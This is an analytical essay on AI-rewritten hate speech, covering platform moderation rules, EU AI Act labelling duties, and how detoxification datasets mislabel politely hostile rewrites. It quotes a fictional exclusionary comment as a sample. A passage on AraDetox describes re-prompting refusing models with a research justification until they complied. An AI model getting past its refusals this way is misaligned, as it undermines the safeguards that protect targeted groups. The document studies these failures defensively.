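An assistant may decline to write "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children", but a resident can write it without help. Once the comment is posted, the platform's moderators have to decide whether it breaks the rules. Readers may also see a notice that AI edited the comment, but the notice doesn't affect whether the comment breaks the rules.

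### What three platforms ban

A hate speech rule can ban a comment for its words, its claim about a group, or what it demands. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers all three. It bans slurs, comparisons of ethnic groups with animals, and "calls or support for exclusion or segregation", which include denying people access to physical spaces. Calling an ethnic group "vermin" breaks the rule on animals, and saying "Keep them out of our schools" about that group breaks the rule on exclusion.

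The polite rewrite probably still breaks the exclusion rule because it supports keeping Velian children out, even though it uses no slur and mentions no animal. Facebook has defined calls for exclusion as attacks since August 2018, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression institute.

Meta loosened the policy in January 2025. Its change log shows that Meta deleted the words "aspirational or conditional statements" from the exclusion rule. "Our schools would be safer without Velian children" is a conditional statement, so a moderator now has to decide whether it amounts to support for exclusion.

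Meta also added a passage in which it says its policies are meant to leave room for people to "call for exclusion or use insulting language" while discussing politics or religion, with immigration as an example. But the rule on access to spaces has an exception only for sex and gender, not ethnicity. A moderator could remove the polite rewrite from a parents' group, leave it up under a news story about immigration, and cite the same policy for both decisions.

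Meta protects migrants from its most serious category of attacks, such as comparisons with animals, but not from calls for exclusion. A writer who changes "Velian children" to "migrant children" in a call for exclusion may therefore avoid breaking Meta's rules, unless Meta treats "migrant" as a local code word for Velians.

Moderators may not apply a rule even when it covers the content. Meta's *Comment stating Romani should not exist* describes a 2025 case from the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A Facebook user wrote that Romani people "should not exist" and were only a problem for the world. Meta left the comment up until the board raised the case, then removed it, citing the ban on calls for exclusion. By then, Meta had deleted a separate policy line that specifically mentioned claims that a group "shouldn't exist". One case can't show how often moderators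 miss such comments, but this comment was much blunter than the Velian rewrite.

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* depends more on what a text claims about a group. It applies to comments as well as videos and bans comparing protected groups to pests, so the source text clearly breaks it. It also bans stereotypes that promote hatred, including "treating them as factual". The polite rewrite presents the danger from Velian children as a fact, so a moderator could remove it under that rule.

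YouTube mentions exclusion in a rule about claims that one group is superior to another, but it has no general ban on calls for exclusion. One of its examples of hate speech is a statement that someone from a protected group "shouldn't be educated in schools because they shouldn't be educated at all", but the Velian comment doesn't go that far.

| Text | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| "Velians are vermin." | Banned as a comparison with animals | Banned as a comparison with pests |
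| "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." | Probably banned as support for exclusion | Banned if the moderator sees a stereotype that promotes hatred |
| "Please keep Velian children out of our schools." | Banned as a call for exclusion | Unclear, because it gives no reason |
| "Our schools would be safer without migrant children." | Probably allowed | Same test as for Velians, because YouTube protects immigration status |

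The second and third texts show why a rewriter can't rely on one general idea of what platforms allow. Deleting "safer" removes the accusation, which matters on YouTube, but makes the demand more direct, which matters on Meta.

TikTok's April 2024 guidelines had the broadest wording of the three, banning "explicit or implicit content that attacks a protected group" (TikTok, 2024). That covers the polite rewrite if the moderator accepts that it implies an attack. A one-line summary TikTok used in 2026 bans attacks based on attributes such as race and religion, and leaves implied attacks to the detailed rules. TikTok's guide to countering hate warns that people often present their own group as victims to justify excluding others. The Velian rewrite's appeal to safety does this without mentioning victims.

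### Room for political argument

Meta's political passage has a reasonable purpose. Governments decide who may enter a country, attend a school or receive a benefit, and people can't debate those decisions if platforms remove every proposal to exclude someone. Voters also benefit from knowing that a candidate for the school board wants Velian children out of the schools. If the platform deletes the candidate's post, Velian parents may learn about the plan only after the election.

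Moderators who enforce a rule about implied meaning can also make mistakes, because they have to infer what a writer meant, often quickly and without knowing the local situation. Some will misread a Velian parent who writes that Velian children would be safer at another school because of bullying.

But an exception for political topics can cover almost anything. A proposal to exclude an ethnic group from public schools is always political, so the topic alone doesn't show whether a post is debating admissions or campaigning against Velians. A rewriting tool makes the exception easier to exploit because it can make abuse look like a contribution to a policy debate. This mainly harms Velian families, who have to keep defending their children's right to attend school.

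YouTube takes a narrower approach. It may make exceptions for content in the public interest, such as parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and "debates over ongoing government actions", but says these exceptions don't permit promoting hate speech. Under a rule like that, a platform could keep a recording of the candidate's speech and remove anonymous comments repeating the same demand. This seems better than an exception for a whole topic, because it protects the public's access to information about people seeking power. The case is harder when the council is actually considering separate schools and a resident supports the plan. If a platform allows the resident's comment, it should do so because it is part of that debate, not because it is polite.

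### What an AI-editing notice tells readers

The same "edited with AI" notice could appear under the polite Velian rewrite and under a Velian parent's letter after a grammar check.

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) states that labels are meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The code comes with free icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified". In user tests, icons with an explicit word were clearer and easier to notice than the others.

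Readers who see only an "AI modified" icon on a comment can't tell whether the software corrected a spelling mistake or replaced "vermin" with "respectfully". Some may assume that the platform has checked the text, while others may blame the software for a demand that came from the writer. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage publishers to add a second layer of information on what the AI changed. For a comment, "AI changed the tone of this text" would be more useful than the icon alone, though readers still wouldn't know what the original demanded.

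Moderators shouldn't treat an AI-editing notice as evidence that a text does or doesn't break the rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a mark or label should not influence a decision about whether content is illegal. The same principle makes sense for platform rules, because a hateful demand excludes the same children whether or not software helped to write it.

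### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, now imposes two legal duties relevant to rewritten text. Providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, must mark its output in a form that software can read. Deployers, who use a system for more than personal purposes, must tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

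Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before then. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the amendment gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, while newer systems had to comply from the start. Both dates have now passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

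The marking duty has an exception for standard editing and another for systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly and considers editing to be more than standard when a material change affects a text's "meaning, style or intent". Rewriting an abusive comment to be polite changes its style, so the new version may need a mark even if it makes the same demand.

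The Commission's examples leave some doubt about which rewrites need marks. Grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation are exempt, but paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning" must be marked. A provider could argue that "and" means all three must change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The table applies the guidelines to four versions of the Velian comment.

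| What the AI does | Mark needed? | Still hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes only "bloody" | Probably not | Yes |
| Translates the comment faithfully | No | Yes |
| Writes "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." | Probably | Yes |
| Writes "I am worried about safety in our schools." | Yes | No, in a neutral setting |

The harmless version most clearly needs a mark, because it changes the meaning most. A platform that treated marked text as suspicious would therefore penalise a rewriter for removing the hostile demand but not for removing a single swear word.

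These sentences may have no mark showing that AI rewrote them. Plain text in a comment box has nowhere to store hidden data about its origin, so the code relies on watermarks, which software embeds in the text itself. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt text shorter than 200 tokens (the short chunks of text that language models process) because current watermarks are too unreliable at that length, though they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. The polite Velian rewrite has only 11 words, so it is exempt. Providers may also let only verified experts use watermark detectors for plain text, so an ordinary reader may be unable to check even a long comment.

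The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. The European Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to comply with Article 50. Providers that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

### Text on matters of public interest

The duty to disclose AI text covers opinions as well as facts, including on local issues. A campaign group that publishes an AI-written article against admitting Velian children would normally have to label it. A resident who posts a comment in a private capacity wouldn't, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities.

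Another exception applies if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the review to cover the substance of the text and include fact-checking, so a spelling check isn't enough. A local newspaper could still use AI to soften a hostile column and publish it without a label if an editor approved it. The exception would no longer apply if the newspaper used AI to reword the column substantially after that approval.

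This may be a sensible division of responsibility, since readers can hold a named editor to account. But it also means a missing label doesn't show that the content is harmless. Human review may reduce factual errors but still let through a polite demand for exclusion, especially if the editor agrees with it.

### When the platform rewrites the comment

A platform that only hosts text its users rewrote elsewhere isn't a deployer under the AI Act. The European Commission encourages it to preserve any marks, but the duty to label belongs to whoever decided to use the AI. If the platform rewrites comments automatically, it makes that decision itself, so it is probably a deployer and may have to label rewritten comments on matters of public interest. If it runs the tool under its own name, it may also be a provider.

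The law on marking doesn't determine who the author is. A writer who sees a suggestion, understands it and chooses to post it has adopted the words. If the platform changes a comment automatically, it shouldn't present the result as the writer's own statement, because the writer hasn't adopted it. If the platform turned the Velian parent's angry demand into a polite request, other parents might quote the request as evidence that Velians see admission as a favour.

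A platform should get the writer's consent for each rewrite before publishing it. It should show the writer both versions, point out any change in meaning, and let the writer edit or withdraw the text. A general permission in the terms of service isn't enough, because few people read the terms and nobody can know in advance what the tool will write. If the writer doesn't answer, the platform can leave the comment unpublished.

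The platform should also keep the source text in an appeals record, separate from any logs of AI output, with limited access and a fixed deletion date. Under the code, a provider may log AI output to help identify it later, but those logs exclude the user's input, which for a rewriting tool is the source text. A log that follows the code would contain "I respectfully feel" but not "vermin", so a reviewer couldn't tell which offence came from the writer and which from the tool. If the writer used an outside chatbot, the platform will have only the rewrite, and it shouldn't require the original for posting.

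On appeal, the version a reviewer should judge depends on what the writer is asking for. If the writer wants a published rewrite to stay up, the reviewer should judge the rewrite as readers would see it. If the writer wants the original restored, the reviewer should judge the original. If the writer is appealing a penalty, the reviewer should consider only what the writer chose to publish.

Penalties matter because they accumulate. On YouTube, three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. Suppose a platform's tool suggests the polite Velian rewrite, the resident accepts it, and a moderator later removes it. The removal is right, but a strike would be unfair, because the platform offered the wording as acceptable and its tool added the word "safer", which implies the accusation. The resident shouldn't get a strike for the source text either, since it was never public. Punishing people for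 drafts would also discourage them from using a tool that might calm them down.

### Testing whether a rewriting feature helps

A rewriting feature can lower a platform's toxicity scores while letting more intolerant comments through. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 comments, of which 600 are rude but tolerant and 400 are intolerant. The platform then offers each writer a polite version, and half the writers in each group accept. The platform now publishes 300 comments that are no longer rude and 200 that are polite but still intolerant.

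If a second filter catches half of the intolerant rewrites and none of the repaired comments, the platform publishes 300 repaired comments and 100 intolerant ones. All 400 sound civil, so the feature would appear to work if judged by toxicity scores. But if publishing an intolerant comment is four times as bad as silencing a legitimate one, the harm (4 × 100 = 400) exceeds the benefit (300).

With m for the share of hostile rewrites that the second filter misses, the feature is worthwhile only when

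4 × 200 × m < 300

so m must be below 0.375, and the filter must catch more than 62.5% of the polite hostility. The average system in SoftHateBench fell well short of that on calm hateful arguments. A platform may have a better filter or a different mix of comments, but the gap is large enough to justify a trial before launch.

In a trial, the platform could randomly assign writers of blocked comments to get either a plain refusal or a refusal with a suggested rewrite. The plain-refusal group is needed because some people would tone down their comments without help. Human readers should count the repaired and the politely intolerant comments published in each group, using the blind reading and implied statements described earlier. The platform should also ask Velian users whether discussions have become easier to join, since a rise in polite exclusion could drive them away even if the average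 comment becomes more civil.

### Model policy clauses

A platform could adapt the following clauses for its own rules.

1. We remove content that calls for, supports or justifies denying people equal access to places, services or rights because of their ethnicity, religion or another protected characteristic. Polite wording makes no difference. Neither does presenting the demand as an opinion, a question, a prediction or a concern.
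2. We allow criticism of policies, institutions and beliefs. We also allow people to report or condemn hateful content. We may keep a public figure's statement available when people need to know about it, but this exception doesn't cover others who repeat the statement to support it.
3. We apply the same rules to rewritten text as to any other text. Using AI to write or edit a comment is neither an excuse nor an offence, and an AI notice doesn't affect our decision.
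4. Our tools may suggest a rewrite, but we publish it only if the writer approves that version. We tell the writer about any change in meaning that we find. We don't penalise writers for unpublished drafts or for accepting our suggestions.
5. When our tool rewrites a comment, we keep the source text, the suggestion and the writer's choice until the time for an appeal has passed. Only people handling reviews and appeals may see this record.
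6. For every rewrite that we review, we record which version we judged, what it implies, which rule we applied, and why we allowed or removed it. We give the writer the reason for a removal.

The first clause covers the polite Velian rewrite, including the conditional form that Meta no longer names. It doesn't cover "The council should admit no more pupils until it has hired more teachers", because that limit would apply to every child. A moderator would still need to judge the purpose and effects of a proposal for separate language classes. The sixth clause requires the moderator to write that judgement down, so that a second reviewer can disagree with something specific.

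## Using rewritten text to train models

A moderator who misjudges a polite rewrite lets one hostile comment through, but a model trained on the same rewrite can repeat the mistake on new texts.

A typical pipeline has a language model rewrite a collection of hateful texts, then labels every source text "toxic" and every rewrite "non-toxic". A classifier trained on the result learns to tell the two groups apart, and a rewriting model learns to turn source texts into rewrites. Suppose the Velian comment is rewritten as "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." Training on pairs like this teaches the classifier to label polite hostility "non-toxic" and the rewriting model to produce it.

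### How the errors add up

Suppose a dataset has 8,000 pairs and 15% of the rewrites are still offensive. If every rewrite is labeled "non-toxic", 1,200 of the 16,000 labels are wrong, or 7.5%. That might be tolerable if the errors were random, because correct labels would outnumber wrong ones for every kind of text and the classifier would still mostly learn the right answers.

But these errors all affect hostile texts written in a civil tone. Suppose 300 of the source texts were also polite and hostile, and were correctly labelled toxic. The training data would then contain 1,500 such texts, 80% of them labelled non-toxic, and the classifier would learn to treat similar texts as probably harmless.

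The same thing happens to the rewriting model. If 1,600 of the source texts are hostile in content and all 1,200 failed rewrites come from them, three-quarters of the model's examples for such texts teach it to make the wording polite while keeping the hostile content.

Testing can hide the problem because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Developers often set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which here would be 1,600 texts with about 120 wrong labels. A classifier that labeled every text correctly would score about 92.5%, while one that reproduced the pipeline's labels, mistakes included, would score 100%.

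A classifier may also learn a shortcut. If people wrote all the toxic training texts and a machine wrote all the non-toxic ones, the classifier can score well by recognising machine writing. It would then tend to label hateful comments as non-toxic if a chatbot had polished them.

These effects are inferred from how models learn, and the numbers are invented. To measure them, a developer could train the same classifier twice, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones, and compare the results on polite hate speech written by people.

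### ParaDeHate

ParaDeHate, the dataset from *LLM in the Loop*, is close to this example in size and design. It has 8,276 pairs, which together cost $3.39 to generate. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replaced the crowd workers used for ParaDetox. The model rewrote each post, then gave yes-or-no answers on whether the two versions had the same meaning and whether the rewrite contained "toxic or offensive content".

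The paper reports no human evaluation of the rewrites. Its claim that the model performs comparably to human annotators depends on an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote the ParaDetox sentences. The researchers trained BART-large, a small language model, separately on the human and machine rewrites. Training on the machine rewrites gave slightly higher automatic scores for non-toxicity (0.98 against 0.96) and much higher scores for fluency (0.91 against 0.71), but lower scores for similarity of meaning (0.70 against 0.85). ParaDetox consists of sentences that people had managed to rewrite, so this experiment provides little evidence about hate speech that people could not rewrite.

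The researchers also compared GPT-4o-mini's toxicity ratings in that experiment with a classifier's and found a kappa of 0.72, but the two systems could both have missed the same hostility.

The published counts raise another doubt because they include no rewrites that failed the meaning or toxicity check. The researchers started with 11,905 posts from four hate speech collections. GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, and a second prompt recovered 474. That leaves 8,276 posts, which is exactly the size of the final dataset. Either every rewrite passed both checks, or the paper doesn't count the failures.

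The refusals probably kept some non-detoxifiable posts out of the dataset. The 474 recovered posts deserve the closest inspection, because the second prompt was a request for "respectful, clear, and empathetic communication while preserving the speaker's core intent". If the core intent is to exclude a group, a rewrite that follows this prompt will sound kind but still be hostile.

In the final evaluation, a toxicity classifier passed 98% of ParaDeHate's rewrites. But it also passed 31% of the unedited hate posts, and 65% after a program had deleted the toxic words. The deletions may have fixed some posts whose only offence was an insult. But because the classifier missed almost a third of the original hate posts, its results can't show that 98% of the rewrites are harmless.

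The paper's sample pairs vary in quality. One fixes a call to choke a noisy golf spectator by turning it into a request to stop them. In another, the original post describes Donald Trump calling the politician Maxine Waters "low IQ" and adds racist and sexist abuse. The rewrite still attributes the "low IQ" remark to Trump, but replaces the abuse with a mention of "additional negative descriptors". A third source text complains about people who agree with everything the writer says. It attacks no group, so the "toxic" class may contain wrong labels too.

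BART-large then learned to rewrite text from these pairs, and the classifier accepted 95% of its output. The model had learned to write text that this classifier accepts, but the paper didn't test whether it had also learned to keep hateful messages intact while making their wording polite.

### When every post must have a rewrite

AraDetox had human checks, but its pipeline gave the models no way to reject a post. El-Haj treated refusals as invalid and had the models try again, explaining when necessary that the task was for research. Each post therefore has eight rewrites, so one non-detoxifiable post could add eight mislabeled texts to the "non-toxic" class.

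One post in the paper's examples calls atheists cows. In Modern Standard Arabic, GPT-5's rewrite says some atheists lack logic in how they present these issues, which limits the criticism to some people and their arguments. Gemini's rewrite says atheists are characterised by deficient thinking, which still insults the whole group. A developer who labels both rewrites "non-toxic" trains a classifier to treat them as equally acceptable.

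In 7% to 13% of the checked rewrites, annotators didn't record the offence as gone. These may not all be failures, because annotators could also answer that the source text had no offence to remove. El-Haj hasn't yet trained a model on the dataset, so the effect of any wrong labels is unknown.

### What a toxicity filter removes

A developer might try to clean the data by running a toxicity classifier over the rewrites before training. This would remove many that still contain a slur, a swear word or an open threat, but leave many that resemble the polite Velian rewrite.

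On average, the systems tested on SoftHateBench flagged 43.5% of calm hateful arguments. A filter with that detection rate would remove 522 of the 1,200 hostile rewrites in the example and leave 678. If it also removed 5% of the 6,800 harmless ones, 7,138 rewrites would remain, 9.5% of them hostile. This would cut the error rate by only about a third, and the remaining errors would be the hardest for the filter to detect. A new classifier trained on this data could learn to miss the same kinds of hostile text.

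Common filters for web text can miss even more. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score web passages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then tested how many of the unsafe passages other systems found.

| Filter | Found among passages scored 1 or more | Found among passages scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 10% | 26% |
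| Maini and colleagues' combined filter | 95% | 75% |

The passages cover many kinds of harm, including dangerous advice and sexual content, so these detection rates are not for hate speech alone. The rates also depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores being correct. If GPT-4o-mini gave a politely hostile passage a 0, a filter's failure to flag it would not count as an error.

The combined filter uses the higher of two models' scores, which makes it strict but also causes false alarms. Relying on scores alone can lead to serious errors. For example, one Llama model that Maini and colleagues tried gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

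### Rewriting web text for pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge collection of general text. Deleting toxic passages from that collection also deletes any useful information they contain, which gives developers a reason to rewrite them instead. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) makes this argument and shows that a general language model can do the rewriting without special training on toxic data.

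Rewriting can reduce the toxicity that classifiers detect. *Detoxification for LLM* reports that training GPT2-XL, an older language model, on rewritten text lowered its probability of producing toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18.

Stereotypes may be harder to remove. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on about 100 million words and measured how often they preferred a stereotypical sentence to an alternative. Removing toxic sentences from the training text reduced this bias significantly, but rewriting them while keeping their meaning reduced it surprisingly little.

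We would expect that if the rewrites removed only the rude words and kept the stereotypes. But Trhlik and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that the rewriting model may have added its own style and biases. Human readers could help decide between these explanations by checking a sample of the rewrites for stereotypes already in the source sentences.

### Rewriting that explains the harm

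Maini and colleagues used a different kind of rewriting. They had a Llama model turn passages scored 1 to 3 into lessons, podcast scripts or conversations that explain why the content is sensitive. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. They turned the worst passages, scored 4 or 5, into dialogues where an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

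A similar version of the Velian comment might be "Some residents wanted to keep Velian children out of school. This was unfair, because every child has the same right to an education." It would fail a test of meaning preservation because it reverses the writer's position. That doesn't matter in training data, since nobody will post it under the writer's name. So even a non-detoxifiable text can become useful training material if the developer is willing to change its message.

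Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag at random points in the harmful passages. The model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. When the model later generated text, a search program could discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

They tested models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After pretraining and safety training, they trained the models further on ordinary maths problems, because this kind of training can weaken a model's safeguards. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

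| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only passages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe passages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8% |

In these tests, the full method made the models comply with fewer harmful requests. The tests didn't measure whether the models would recognise or produce a polite call to exclude Velian children.

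The published check on the rewrites couldn't detect such a call either. Maini and colleagues counted how often phrases from a list appeared before and after rewriting. The list for hate includes "racial slurs", "ethnic segregation" and "exclusionary rhetoric", which are more typical of writing about hate than of hateful writing. Neither the crude Velian comment nor its polite rewrite contains any phrase on the list, but a lesson condemning racial slurs does. They acknowledge that the count shouldn't fall to zero, because good explanations mention sensitive subjects. They don't report having people check the finished rewrites for remaining offence.

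Any errors can also spread to later research. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused the same rewritten datasets to study when pretraining should first include them. If some of the lessons in those datasets still contain a stereotype, the new models learned from it too.

### The case for keeping labelled harmful text

In the results above, models trained only on the safest passages complied with more harmful requests than models trained on raw web text. Maini and colleagues argue that a model trained without harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

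Sam and colleagues found further support by comparing models that saw the rewritten and tagged material from the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, the models that never saw it were the least safe immediately after pretraining, and those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. When the search program used the warning tags, starting at the beginning worked best. The two studies share data, model design and several authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

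The argument for keeping offensive rewrites in training data is strongest for moderation tools, because a classifier can hardly learn to recognise polite calls for exclusion if developers have removed every example. Deleting all hostile text about Velians could also remove news reports and Velians' own accounts of how people treat them.

But keeping harmful text helps only if the labels are right. Maini and colleagues put warning tags only in passages they had scored as unsafe, so the model also learns from the absence of a tag. If a scoring system gives the polite Velian rewrite a 0, the model learns to treat it as ordinary safe text. Tags on cruder comments might even reinforce this by teaching the model that hostility always comes with insults.

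Trhlik and colleagues' results seem to favour deletion instead. Both findings can be true, because a model trained without toxic sentences may show fewer stereotypes and still be worse at refusing harmful requests. The rewriting methods also differed. One kept the meaning of the toxic text, while the other explained why the text was harmful. Developers should therefore keep harmful passages that people or tools can label reliably, and leave out doubtful ones until someone has checked them.

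### Repairing a dataset

The remedies below follow from the errors these pipelines can make. Maini and colleagues measured a benefit from warning tags, but not for polite hate, so developers should test each remedy.

A developer should keep the source text, the rewriting strategy and the rest of the label record with each pair. Then, if an audit finds that recasting claims as opinions causes most failures, the developer can find every pair made that way. It also helps to record which model and prompt produced the rewrite and whether the model refused at first. All rewrites of one source text should go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise a model could be tested on a near copy of something it was trained on.

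The next step is to exclude or relabel the failures. The right choice depends on what the developer is training.

| Outcome of the rewrite | For a classifier | For a rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Label the rewrite harmless. | Keep the pair. |
| Replacement | Label the rewrite harmless. | Exclude the pair, or add a warning about the lost meaning, as *DetoxLLM* does. |
| Residual offence | Label the rewrite hateful. | Exclude the pair, or replace the rewrite with a refusal and a reason. |
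| Distortion | Label the rewrite hateful. | Exclude the pair. |

At a minute per pair, one person could check 8,000 pairs in about 133 hours. This costs far more than generating them, but many projects can afford it. For a larger dataset, reviewers can start with rewrites that mention a group and those the model first refused to write, then check a random sample of the rest. They should also correct the test data, because errors there may make a better classifier appear worse.

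The relabelled failures can then be used as hard examples to train a detector. In the example with 8,000 pairs, correcting the 1,200 labels would raise the share of polite hostile texts labelled toxic from 20% to 100%. It would also weaken the shortcut of treating machine-written text as non-toxic, because the toxic class would include machine-written texts.

This correction can create a new shortcut. Suppose that all 1,200 hostile rewrites mention Velians, but only 200 harmless texts in the dataset do. About 86% of the polite texts mentioning Velians would then be hateful, and the classifier might learn to flag the name itself. The developer should add harmless texts that closely match the hostile ones:

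- "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without cars at the gate." This keeps the polite wording but targets no group.
- "I respectfully feel our schools are better for having Velian children." This keeps the group but supports its inclusion.

With 1,000 more harmless texts about Velians, the name alone would no longer predict the label. People should write some of these texts and a machine should write the others, so that the writing style doesn't predict the label either.

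Finally, the developer should test the classifier on human-written implicit hate that was not used in training. The developer could use the tweets from US hate groups that ElSherief and colleagues collected, though these won't cover every local coded term or a formal letter to a school board. The test should also include harmless texts on the same subjects, and the developer should report missed hate and false alarms separately.

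Developers should test a rewriting model separately, on source texts that people have judged non-detoxifiable. Readers who haven't seen those texts should judge the output, and refusals shouldn't count as failures.
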